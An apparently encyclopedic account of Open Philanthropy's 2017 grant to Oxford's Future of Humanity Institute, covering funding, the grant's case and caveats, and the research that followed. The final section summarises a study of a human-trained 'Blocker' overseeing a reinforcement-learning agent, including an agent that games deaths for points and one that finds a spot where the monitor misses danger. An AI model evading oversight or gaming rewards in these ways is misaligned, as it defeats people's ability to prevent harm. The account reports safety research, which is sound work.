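# Open Philanthropy's 2017 general support grant to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

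## The Future of Humanity Institute and its funders before 2017

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024. Its staff studied humanity's long-run prospects and the dangers that could cut them short. In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) to FHI for general support. The recipient can spend general support on any of its work, whereas a project grant pays for a specific piece of research. FHI's director had complained publicly that a shortage of unrestricted money was distorting the institute's research.

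FHI's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, founded the institute in 2005, initially for three years. James Martin provided the first funding through the Oxford school named after him. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history written as the institute closed, Sandberg (2024) calls it surprising that FHI ever started, since academic funders prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had none of these. FHI was administratively part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and kept an association with the Oxford Martin School, according to a notice appended to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Its tie to the faculty mattered a good deal in the years before it closed.

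In its early years FHI worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs or technology to improve people's abilities. It also developed an interest in existential risk, which is any risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew too long. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom turned the chapter into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014 and sold very well.

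In it, Bostrom argues that machines could go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that this could produce an extremely powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests, possibly causing human extinction. The agent need not be malicious or confused. In his best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips.

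By the end of 2016 about 24 people worked at FHI, counting research associates and support staff, a third more than a year earlier. The Future of Humanity Institute, in its annual review for 2016, named four research areas:

- Macrostrategy asked which considerations matter most for humanity's long-run future. It took in work on existential risk, on the limits of future technology and on why no one has seen signs of alien life.
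- Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and avoid serious harm. FHI researchers met colleagues from the AI company DeepMind every week. Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, on how people could repeatedly interrupt certain systems that learn from rewards without the systems learning from the interruptions.
- AI strategy, which most people later called AI governance, dealt with the ways politics, institutions and trends will shape advanced AI. Bostrom wrote on whether AI developers should share their work openly, and FHI staff gave evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament.
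- Biotechnology safety was the newest of the four. FHI had just hired Piers Millett, its first specialist in international policy on biotechnology.

FHI claimed a "comparative advantage" in AI strategy and planned to make it a stronger focus in 2017.

### How FHI paid its way

By Sandberg's figures, 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. The school gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for a programme on future technology. Amlin gave £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. These contributions total a little over £4 million in a decade. The percentages leave out research grants that FHI also held, such as a European Union project in its first years, so they cover its main backers but not all of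 its income.

Some of this money required FHI to do specific work. The EU project, which ran from 2006 to 2008, was on human enhancement. FHI's staff had to produce "deliverables" for the funder and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about more, but with only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, they had little to spare. Academics from outside the institute also sat on its appointment panels, and this favoured candidates whose output other academics would recognise.

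Amlin's money made up a fifth of the total. Insurers relied on the same few models of catastrophe losses, and Amlin wanted to know whether a flaw in those models could harm many firms at once. FHI's researchers worked on this until 2015, when they produced a scoring system for systemic risk. Sandberg judges the research useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it to another Oxford collaboration.

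Bostrom wrote on the web forum LessWrong, in a comment that Sandberg reprints, that FHI's work was scattered largely because it lacked unrestricted funds and any guarantee of future funding. "We have to chase academic funding pots", he wrote, and this led to work "less relevant to the important problems we would rather be working on". He was replying to someone who doubted that a donation to FHI would buy much research on AI risk, and he added that it would be unfortunate if donors held the less relevant work against the institute. Bostrom had a reason to make this argument, since he was trying to raise money. But Sandberg, who had no more money to raise when he wrote in 2024, also recalls that researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills".

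The lack of guaranteed funding was a separate problem. A project grant ends on a fixed date, and the next one may not have arrived by then. An institute can cover the gap with unrestricted reserves, savings it may use for any purpose, but it cannot build them from money tied to a project.

FHI's grants grew after *Superintelligence*. In 2015 its researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that was running the first grant competition for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty. FHI also had a part in a new AI research centre at Cambridge, for which the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million, as reported in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). FHI counted £1.4 million in new pledges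 in 2016.

Success had brought FHI money for subjects much closer to its interests than insurance, but most of the new money still came as grants for particular projects and centres, which the institute had to apply for one at a time. The Martin School's second round of funding had run only to 2014 and Amlin's to 2016. Open Philanthropy (2017) listed FHI's other current funders as the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals. FHI was then taking in and spending around £1 million a year, most of it from academic grants that Open Philanthropy called "lumpy and hard to predict".

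### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, and Good Ventures, a foundation, created Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures supplied most of the money, so the same award can appear in two places. Good Ventures' *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) lists the March 2017 grant among the foundation's own, for the same $1,995,425.

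Open Philanthropy named risks from AI a priority cause in March 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), published that August, is the fullest early statement of its reasons, though the staff labelled it a "shallow" overview. They had taken an interest because the stakes looked very high and few philanthropists were paying attention. They did not endorse everything in *Superintelligence*, but they found its central worry plausible, partly because of human evolution. Humans diverged from their nearest ancestors only recently, so the gain in intelligence may have been small on an absolute scale, yet it left the welfare of many other species dependent on human decisions. A modest further gain in machines might have effects just as large. The staff also thought machine learning had made much more progress in acquiring knowledge than in acquiring appropriate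 goals.

Open Philanthropy's staff acknowledged that nobody knew when such systems would arrive or how fast they would improve. Narrower AI tools, which do not pursue goals in the world, might come first and change the whole problem. Early work might also be wasted, because others would do the important research once the danger was closer and easier to understand. But the staff cited a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would exist within ten years, and argued that a research field takes a long time to grow. They had looked for good arguments that preparation was not worthwhile and found the ones they met "largely unconvincing". Their case depends on both the plausibility of the danger and its very large stakes, so it will not persuade a reader who puts the plausibility near zero. The overview offered such a reader little beyond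 analogies and expert opinion.

Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that advanced AI's effect on military power and relations between states might be among the most serious and least studied risks. Open Philanthropy's staff believed that FHI had not made this a major focus.

By then, some of Open Philanthropy's money was already going to Oxford through the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition. Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million, about $6 million of it for the competition. Open Philanthropy's staff followed the applications, concluded that there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover, and recommended adding $1,186,000. The competition drew nearly 300 applicants and made 37 awards worth about $7 million. The largest award listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*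 was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which FHI was to run jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans at FHI received two smaller awards, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015).

It is unclear how much of this money came from Open Philanthropy. The University of Oxford named both Musk and Open Philanthropy as the source of the joint centre's grant but gave no split, and Open Philanthropy's own account does not break down its contribution by recipient. Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the whole round, and a sixth of FHI's $1.8 million would be about $300,000. This estimate is rough because Open Philanthropy meant its contribution for proposals that would otherwise have missed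 out, and the largest award of the round may well not have been one of them. Part of the joint centre's money was also meant for Cambridge.

### The size of the field

A grant of $2 million was large by the standards of AI safety at the time. The best contemporary figures come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar 2017), a survey that the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, published a few weeks before the grant. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machines more intelligent than humans. The total includes work on AI strategy, ethics and outreach as well as technical research.

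| Estimated spending, $ million | Technical AI safety | AI strategy | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| 2015 | 2.35 | 0.93 | 3.28 |
| 2016 | 4.66 | 1.50 | 6.56 |
| 2017 (forecast) | 5.66 | 2.14 | 10.5 |

In 2014 the AI safety field consisted almost entirely of FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that does mathematical research on the subject. In 2016 more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme, but most were tiny. Farquhar guessed that DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. For comparison, Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) puts recent annual spending on AI safety in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

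Farquhar attached many caveats to the survey. It leaves out mainstream computer science that might prove relevant, and for organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, Farquhar estimated the proportion. The industry figures rest on conversations about how researchers spent their time and on a loose assumption that each one cost a company $300,000 a year. This can exaggerate growth, because when a researcher left a non-profit for DeepMind or OpenAI, measured spending on that researcher could rise about tenfold without a matching rise in output. Several researchers had made that move. Farquhar calls the forecast for 2017 "a very loose guess", and its total is unclear. The detailed breakdown comes to $9.09 million, with no figure for training in rationality. The headline figure of $10.5 million seems to include about $1 million for that training and a remainder that Farquhar does not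 explain.

Farquhar also found that budgets for AI strategy were growing more slowly than the rest. The text puts their growth in 2016 at about 20%, but the breakdown shows a rise of some 60%. Both figures are below the growth in technical spending, which doubled that year. Strategy's share of the field fell from 46% in 2014 to 23% in 2016. Farquhar thought this was because nobody had worked out how to train people for non-technical work, whereas the route into technical research was easier to specify. FHI and the centre it ran jointly with Cambridge were still the only large group working on AI strategy.

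Farquhar's short staff biography at the Centre for Effective Altruism, *Seb Farquhar*, lists a post as project manager at FHI with responsibility for external relations. The Future of Life Institute, one of FHI's funders, paid for the research. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, and Farquhar published the underlying data and asked for corrections. But they are a reason for some caution about the suggestion that strategy work was falling behind, because FHI stood to gain most if donors acted on it.

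Farquhar also warned in the survey of a "funding cliff", because the academic grants then supporting FHI and the other winners of the 2015 competition were due to end in 2018.

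## March 2017: the terms of the grant and the case made for it

FHI planned to add £1 million of the £1,620,452 grant to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the remaining £620,452 on new junior staff. These figures come from Open Philanthropy's public page on the grant, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), where its staff gave their reasons for the grant and their doubts about it. FHI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

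At spending of £1 million a year, the old reserves would have lasted FHI about four months and the new ones about sixteen. But FHI expected its costs to rise, and its first-quarter update gave a forecast of £1.3 million for the year (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). At that rate, the old reserves would have lasted three months and the new ones about twelve.

Open Philanthropy's staff gave two examples of what FHI could do with the extra reserves. It could make a job offer without waiting to hear about a pending grant application, and it could promise researchers that their salaries would continue through gaps between grants. Suppose ten researchers each cost £60,000 a year, and their grants all end nine months before the next ones start. Keeping all ten would cost £450,000, which is more than FHI's old reserves and about a third of the new ones.

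With Open Philanthropy's money, FHI expected its funds and pledged income to last until early 2020, well past the sharp drop in funding that Farquhar had warned about for 2018. This allowed for three new hires but no further growth.

Unrestricted money would also pay for things academic funders rarely cover. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, gave personal assistants, outside contractors and recruits with fewer formal qualifications as examples. His examples appeared in a list of suggestions for individual donors that Open Philanthropy published in late 2016, while the grant was still pending.

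Open Philanthropy also made a smaller grant, which its staff considered part of the larger one but made earlier for logistical reasons, so they wrote a single case for both. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) records the smaller grant as £88,922 ($115,652) for hiring Piers Millett, the biotechnology policy specialist who had recently joined FHI. The two grants total £1,709,374, which is why the Future of Humanity Institute announced a grant of £1.7 million.

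### The case for FHI

Nick Beckstead, the grant investigator, examined the possible grant and made the case for it. He began with Bostrom, whom he considered "a particularly original and insightful thinker" on AI, global catastrophic risks and technology strategy. He thought *Superintelligence* was FHI's most significant work so far and the best strategic analysis yet written of the risks from advanced AI. He saw increasing Bostrom's output as a key potential benefit of the grant.

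Beckstead also admired FHI's other researchers for their breadth, their philosophical sophistication, and their values, which matched those of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Shared values matter a good deal when a grant is for general support. Open Philanthropy's staff said they were also interested in FHI because they wanted to strengthen the effective altruism movement for its own sake.

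Open Philanthropy's staff counted the collaboration with DeepMind in FHI's favour because they regarded DeepMind as one of the leading developers of AI. FHI had hired Owain Evans and hosted two other machine learning researchers, David Krueger and Jan Leike, and Leike had since moved to DeepMind. In the suggestions for donors, Dewey called it very promising for FHI to give such people a good place to work on AI risk, especially if they went on to prominent laboratories.

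Beckstead called FHI a "shovel-ready" opportunity, meaning that it could use money at once. Few organisations working on AI risk could do so. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that Open Philanthropy had pursued two kinds of AI grant in 2016. Some created new places for technical safety research at universities, and others went to existing organisations that were ready for more money. He included about $2 million for FHI in the 2016 total, so the decision was made some months before the award.

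Finally, the staff knew of no other group with a comparable focus on strategic questions about AI or a comparable record of work on them. Farquhar's survey of the field supports them on this.

Most of this case consists of one investigator's impressions. The staff cited no outside assessment of FHI's research, although they used one for another grant that Beckstead investigated later in 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, a very positive review from an outstanding machine learning researcher helped persuade the staff to increase their support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose work they had found hard to judge. FHI's strategic work may have been easier to evaluate, since anyone at Open Philanthropy could read *Superintelligence*. But the grant page offers little to persuade a reader who did not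 already share Beckstead's opinion of the book.

Open Philanthropy did not expect its public pages to persuade everyone. In an essay on "hits-based giving", it compared philanthropy to venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. Under this approach, its staff would not require strong evidence before funding something or expect to justify every decision fully in writing, and would prefer to "support strong leadership with no strings (or minimal strings) attached". Staff first wrote internal cases for their grants, which other people later turned into public pages, so Beckstead may have given his colleagues more evidence than the public saw. The FHI grant closely fits the essay's description of an ideal opportunity, including a trusted staff member who is excited about a thinker with an unusual perspective.

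### The reservations

The staff published four concerns about FHI:

- Junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior scientist of the kind who normally runs a research group. Independence had its benefits, but the staff thought that more guidance might help them choose better projects or carry them out more effectively.
- A large share of FHI's most valuable work seemed to come from Bostrom.
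- FHI had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.
- Its technical proficiency in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, so its researchers might miss important points in these fields or lack credibility when they wrote about them. The staff hoped that Millett and other recent and forthcoming recruits would help.

The concern about Bostrom is the most damaging to the case for the grant. His own work already had funding and he gave junior researchers fairly little guidance, so the staff warned that the impact of more money "may scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that FHI's impact might grow by much less than its budget. Suppose, for illustration, that FHI produces 100 units of valuable research a year on £1 million, 60 from Bostrom and 40 from everyone else. A second £1 million could double the rest of the staff but could not duplicate Bostrom's work, so it would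 add only 40 units. It would add fewer still if the new researchers were weaker than the existing ones or had even less supervision.

Beckstead's hope that the grant would increase Bostrom's output is hard to reconcile with this. If Bostrom's work already had funding, more money could help him only indirectly. It might have reduced the fundraising he had complained about, or paid for assistants and contractors of the kind Dewey mentioned. Dewey also noted that FHI's staff had helped Bostrom with *Superintelligence*, so additional researchers might have helped with his next project. These benefits are plausible, but Open Philanthropy's staff did not describe any of them on the grant page or estimate how much of Bostrom's time the money would free.

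The rest of the case is stronger. The warning about scale applies mainly to the £620,452 for new staff. The £1 million in reserves was meant to help FHI keep its existing researchers, so its value depends on how likely FHI was to lose them when their grants ran out. FHI also didn't need another researcher as good as Bostrom to be useful in AI strategy, because there was so little other work in the field that even moderately good research might add a lot.

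The grant would most directly increase the work of junior researchers, and Open Philanthropy's staff offered the least evidence about that work. They praised the breadth and values of FHI's researchers in general, but the only piece of research they named was Bostrom's book. They also had doubts about how well FHI supervised its junior researchers. FHI's past record was therefore a poor guide to what the new posts would produce. The staff added that Bostrom's way of dividing his attention was deliberate and "does not necessarily seem unreasonable". That is fair, since supervising takes time away from his own research, but it also suggests that they did not expect the supervision to improve.

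The staff ended with six questions to ask later:

- Whom had FHI hired, and what had they produced?
- What was the most important research output from FHI's staff?
- Had the additional reserves been useful, and if so, how?
- How were the collaborations with industrial AI laboratories going?
- Had FHI succeeded in applying for other grants?
- What had Millett produced at FHI?

The questions cover both uses of the money, but none is directly about supervision or policy experience. The staff set no date for a review and did not say what answers would count as success.

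### How the grant compared with others

Farquhar forecast that the whole AI safety field would spend $10.5 million in 2017, and the $1,995,425 grant equals about 19% of that. The comparison exaggerates the grant's immediate effect, because FHI meant to save most of the money. The part for junior staff was about $764,000, or 7% of the forecast, and FHI could spread it over several years. FHI also worked on subjects other than AI.

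Open Philanthropy made several other large AI grants that year.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | March 2017 | $1,995,425 | none stated | n/a |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | July 2017 | $2.4 million | 4 years | $0.6 million |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years | $1.25 million |

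FHI, MIRI and OpenAI all received general support, whereas Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes support for technical research. Karnofsky had counted both the Montreal grant and FHI's in the total of about $11 million for 2016, and FHI's was a little under a fifth of it. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, he reported roughly $40 million in AI grants, of which $30 million went to OpenAI.

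In the same month, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit AI developer in San Francisco, about fifteen times as much as it gave FHI. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. The staff thought that if AI capable of transforming the world arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that, like FHI, worked only on reducing risk. Because Open Philanthropy was paying OpenAI largely for a say in how a leading developer behaved, we can infer little from the difference in size about what it thought of FHI's research.

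The grant exceeded a full year of FHI's income. Spread over the period to early 2020, it comes to nearly £600,000 a year, or a bit over a third of FHI's income if its other funding held steady at £1 million a year. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's money, partly to protect its independence. Dewey had also encouraged individuals to give to FHI so that it would keep a variety of funders.

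The staff did not explain on the grant page why they chose £1 million for reserves. In their suggestions for donors, they acknowledged that a wide range of amounts could often be justified, and that they often chose a grant's exact size "non-systematically and somewhat arbitrarily". Beckstead wrote there that he tended to favour larger grants to organisations like FHI than Open Philanthropy's other decision-makers did. He nevertheless advised individual donors interested in AI risk to choose MIRI first and FHI second, because he saw a bigger funding gap at MIRI. He knew that a grant to FHI was on its way, so his advice was not a criticism of it.

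### Beckstead's ties to FHI

Beckstead had worked for the institute he was assessing. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, that he spent a summer at FHI while writing a philosophy dissertation that took up some of Bostrom's arguments about the far future. His first job after the doctorate was a research fellowship at FHI, where he stayed for almost two years until Open Philanthropy made him an offer. His personal *About Me* page dates the move to 2014. Dewey, the other staff member who publicly recommended FHI in 2016, was also a former FHI researcher.

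Beckstead disclosed the connection several months before the award, writing in the suggestions for donors, "Note that I used to work at FHI". Dewey's recommendation of FHI in the same post has no such note. The current grant page does not mention that either of them had worked there.

The FHI page may have included this information in March 2017 and lost it later. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the case for a grant. The OpenAI page from March 2017 still discloses that two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them.

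Open Philanthropy accepted such ties as a drawback of its approach. In the essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky wrote that the staff who knew a field best would often be friends with the people they funded, and that excluding those staff would mean missing some of the best opportunities. The safeguards were to tell decision-makers about relevant connections, look for opposing views and consult colleagues without such ties. Karnofsky and Cari Tuna of Good Ventures had to approve every grant.

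Beckstead's time at FHI probably made him a better-informed investigator. The concern about unsupervised junior researchers, for instance, is something a former research fellow would know about. But the strongest parts of the case were his judgements of Bostrom and other recent colleagues. Friendship or loyalty would be most likely to bias those judgements, so an outside assessment would have been especially useful.

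Beckstead, who investigated the FHI grant, also influenced funding well beyond FHI. He investigated the 2017 grant to MIRI and, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the much larger award to FHI in 2018. By the end of 2017 he was also managing the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled money from individual donors. That December, a donor who reviewed AI safety organisations every year described him as probably the field's most important funder. The reviewer admired Beckstead and thought he probably knew far more about the subject than the reviewer did, but worried about the field's health depending on one person. Beckstead could not approve Open Philanthropy's grants alone, and his colleagues were often more cautious than he was. In the long term, though, Karnofsky wanted the best-informed staff member in each field to make most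 of the decisions in it.

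## 2017 to mid-2018: what the institute did with the money

Nobody can say exactly what Open Philanthropy's £1,620,452 paid for, because FHI could spend it on any of its work and planned to keep well over half in reserve. Researchers rarely mention support from reserves in their papers' acknowledgements.

Other funders were also paying for much of the same work. The Future of Humanity Institute expected its money to last until early 2020. At the £1.3 million a year it forecast for 2017, it would spend around £3.6 million by then. Even if the institute spent the whole grant in that time, more than half of that total would have to come from elsewhere.

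Timing also makes it hard to tell which work the grant supported. The well-known report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to cause harm over the following five years or so. It came out in February 2018, almost a year after the grant, but it grew out of a workshop held before the grant, which Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Seven of the 26 authors gave FHI as an affiliation, and one, Helen Toner, worked at Open Philanthropy. The only funder they thanked was the Future of Life Institute, whose grant supported the work "in part".

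Open Philanthropy's grant came too late to fund the workshop. It may have paid some salaries during the year of research and writing that followed, but the report does not mention it. Since Brundage was already at FHI and the project was under way, the report would probably have appeared without the grant.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make familiar attacks easier to carry out. Someone sending fraudulent emails, for example, had to choose between many crude messages and a few tailored to their victims, and automation could let them send many tailored ones. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as swarms of tiny drones and impersonation with synthetic speech. They urged AI researchers to consider misuse when deciding what to work on and to explore assessing risks before publication. They did not settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run,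 but they thought protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

Open Philanthropy has publicly tied the grant to one activity, FHI's Governance of AI Program. The grant may also have helped with a study of human oversight that FHI researchers finished in mid-2017. A widely reported survey of AI researchers was nearly complete before the money arrived.

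### Staff and finances

FHI's forecast included three planned hires but does not show whom FHI hired. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) lists two new employees, Tanya Singh, a temporary administrator, and Laura Pomarius, a web officer. Two existing staff members were leaving, Kathryn Mecrow for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Sebastian Farquhar to begin a doctorate. FHI also took on several research interns and secured 50% more office space, which it intended to share with a proposed Institute for Effective Altruism. Its financial forecast had not changed.

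Neither of the new employees was a researcher. Hiring them could still be a good use of general support, because academic funders seldom pay for such posts and FHI's researchers depended on good administration. Sandberg reprints a photograph of the Governance of AI team that includes both of them, but FHI did not say which funds paid their salaries.

### The Governance of AI Program

On its page about a later award to FHI, Open Philanthropy wrote that the 2017 general support "helped fund part of the Governance of AI program". It did not give an amount or name the posts the money paid for. The programme had other backers too. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) thanked the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute alongside Open Philanthropy.

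Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who was already a research associate at FHI, spoke at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017. The Centre for Effective Altruism published the talk, in which he argued that superhuman AI in strategically important fields could destabilise international politics and that research on it was urgent. According to Sandberg, Dafoe joined FHI that year to establish the programme. FHI's researchers had come to believe that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, since companies and governments would still have to implement it.

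The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced the programme in its update for the last quarter of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. Its staff would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but concentrate on more advanced systems that did not yet exist. Dafoe told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that almost a dozen people were working on these questions (*Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). By March 2018 the group was calling itself the Centre for the Governance of AI, a name it kept when it left Oxford in 2021.

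Before it received the grant, FHI had already planned to do more work on AI strategy, so it might well have started something similar anyway. The reserves would have made it easier to recruit people without waiting for another funder, as Open Philanthropy had hoped. The programme may also have eased Open Philanthropy's concern that FHI's junior researchers lacked senior supervision, because an established political scientist now led their team. Both benefits are plausible, but no published account confirms them.

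#### Dafoe's research agenda

Dafoe wrote the first draft of a research agenda for the new field in July 2017 and released the full version in August 2018. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) distinguished the field, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use AI, from AI safety, which deals with technical questions about how to build it.

Dafoe illustrated the problem with a hypothetical laboratory. Its staff conclude that with a big push they could develop superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, cyber-operations or military strategy within six to 24 months. They do not know which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. He wanted researchers to work out in advance what to tell the laboratory, governments and the public, and which international agreements could prevent a dangerous race.

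He divided the research into three clusters:

- The technical landscape covers what AI might be able to do, how quickly it might improve and how hard the safety problems are.
- AI politics covers the interests and conflicts of companies, governments and the public, including surveillance, job losses and military competition.
- Ideal governance covers the values and institutions that people would want to guide the transition to advanced AI.

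Dafoe worried most about four possible catastrophes. AI could help a dictatorship entrench itself, or provoke a war between great powers. People could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values. Even without any of these, competition could push everyone to keep sacrificing what they care about for more power and wealth. In each case, the people who create the danger would bear only part of the harm, so they would have too little reason to prevent it. A race would make this worse, because safety work takes time that a competitor might use to get ahead.

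Dafoe believed that the right institutions could greatly reduce these risks, and perhaps eliminate them. The opening chapters make a stronger case for studying this claim than for accepting it, since he was still asking others to investigate whether rival states would agree to such institutions. He deliberately did not say which questions should come first. But the agenda gave newcomers a place to start, and Farquhar had blamed the slow growth of AI strategy partly on the lack of a clear route into the field. The agenda also put military power and international relations at the centre of FHI's work on AI, subjects that Open Philanthropy's staff had found missing in 2015.

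#### Ding's report on China

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of Chinese policy, was an early publication from the programme. It drew on his own translations of Chinese policy documents, on statistics about the AI industry, and on conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. It was published in March 2018, eight months after China's State Council issued a national plan to lead the world in AI.

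Ding disputed the common view that this plan started China's AI policy and that the central government controlled everything. Local governments and companies had already made their own plans, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan. Ministries, companies, universities and local governments were all pursuing their own interests.

He also disputed the claim that China was winning an AI arms race. He compared countries by estimating each one's share of the world total for four drivers of AI development and averaging the four shares.

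| Driver | Measures | China, % | United States, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, funding for makers of one type of chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts, presentations at a major conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | Number of AI companies, investment in them | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

On this index, China had about half the AI capability of the United States. Some people argued that China's advantage in data would outweigh its weaknesses. Ding calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States. The multiple calculated from his figures is a little over five.

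The index is crude, as Ding acknowledged. The number of phone users is a poor measure of the quality of a country's data, and the equal weights are arbitrary. The commercial average also does not reflect a rapid change. Chinese companies received 6.6% of the world's investment in AI companies from 2012 to 2016, but Chinese start-ups received 48% of global equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, more than American start-ups did.

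Ding found some serious discussion of AI safety in China, including a book by researchers at the technology company Tencent that called for strong regulation. But contact with Western researchers was rare. Only one of the more than 150 people at a major 2017 conference on beneficial AI in California worked at a Chinese institution.

Ding named no funder on the title page. His report is indirectly connected to the grant because it came from a programme that Open Philanthropy said it had partly funded.

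### Blocking an AI agent's mistakes

FHI's technical researchers were studying how a system could learn without causing a disaster. In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") tries different actions and learns from the rewards that follow. It usually has to take a bad action to learn that the action is bad. This does no harm in a computer game, but a self-driving car that learned this way could hit pedestrians.

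*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested a possible solution on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a second program, the "Blocker", on these decisions to recognise dangerous actions. The Blocker took over from the person while the agent continued learning at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

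Since nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, the researchers chose an event in each game to count as one.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

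Without any oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The researchers also tried penalising an agent without blocking its actions, which reduced catastrophes but never eliminated them. In Pong, the agent seemed to forget how bad catastrophes were as training continued, so it had to relearn this.

Road Runner was harder because an agent that died at the right moment could replay part of the first level and collect more points than it would on the second. An early Blocker prevented this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, where the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training data, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The rate still did not reach zero, and even one failure could be too many if the risk were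 a real catastrophe.

The researchers' main doubt about scaling up was the human time required. They estimated this as C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to around 100,000. Starting with such an agent would have taken about 110 days of human labour, because the person would have had to wait much longer to see enough mistakes. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimated at least a year.

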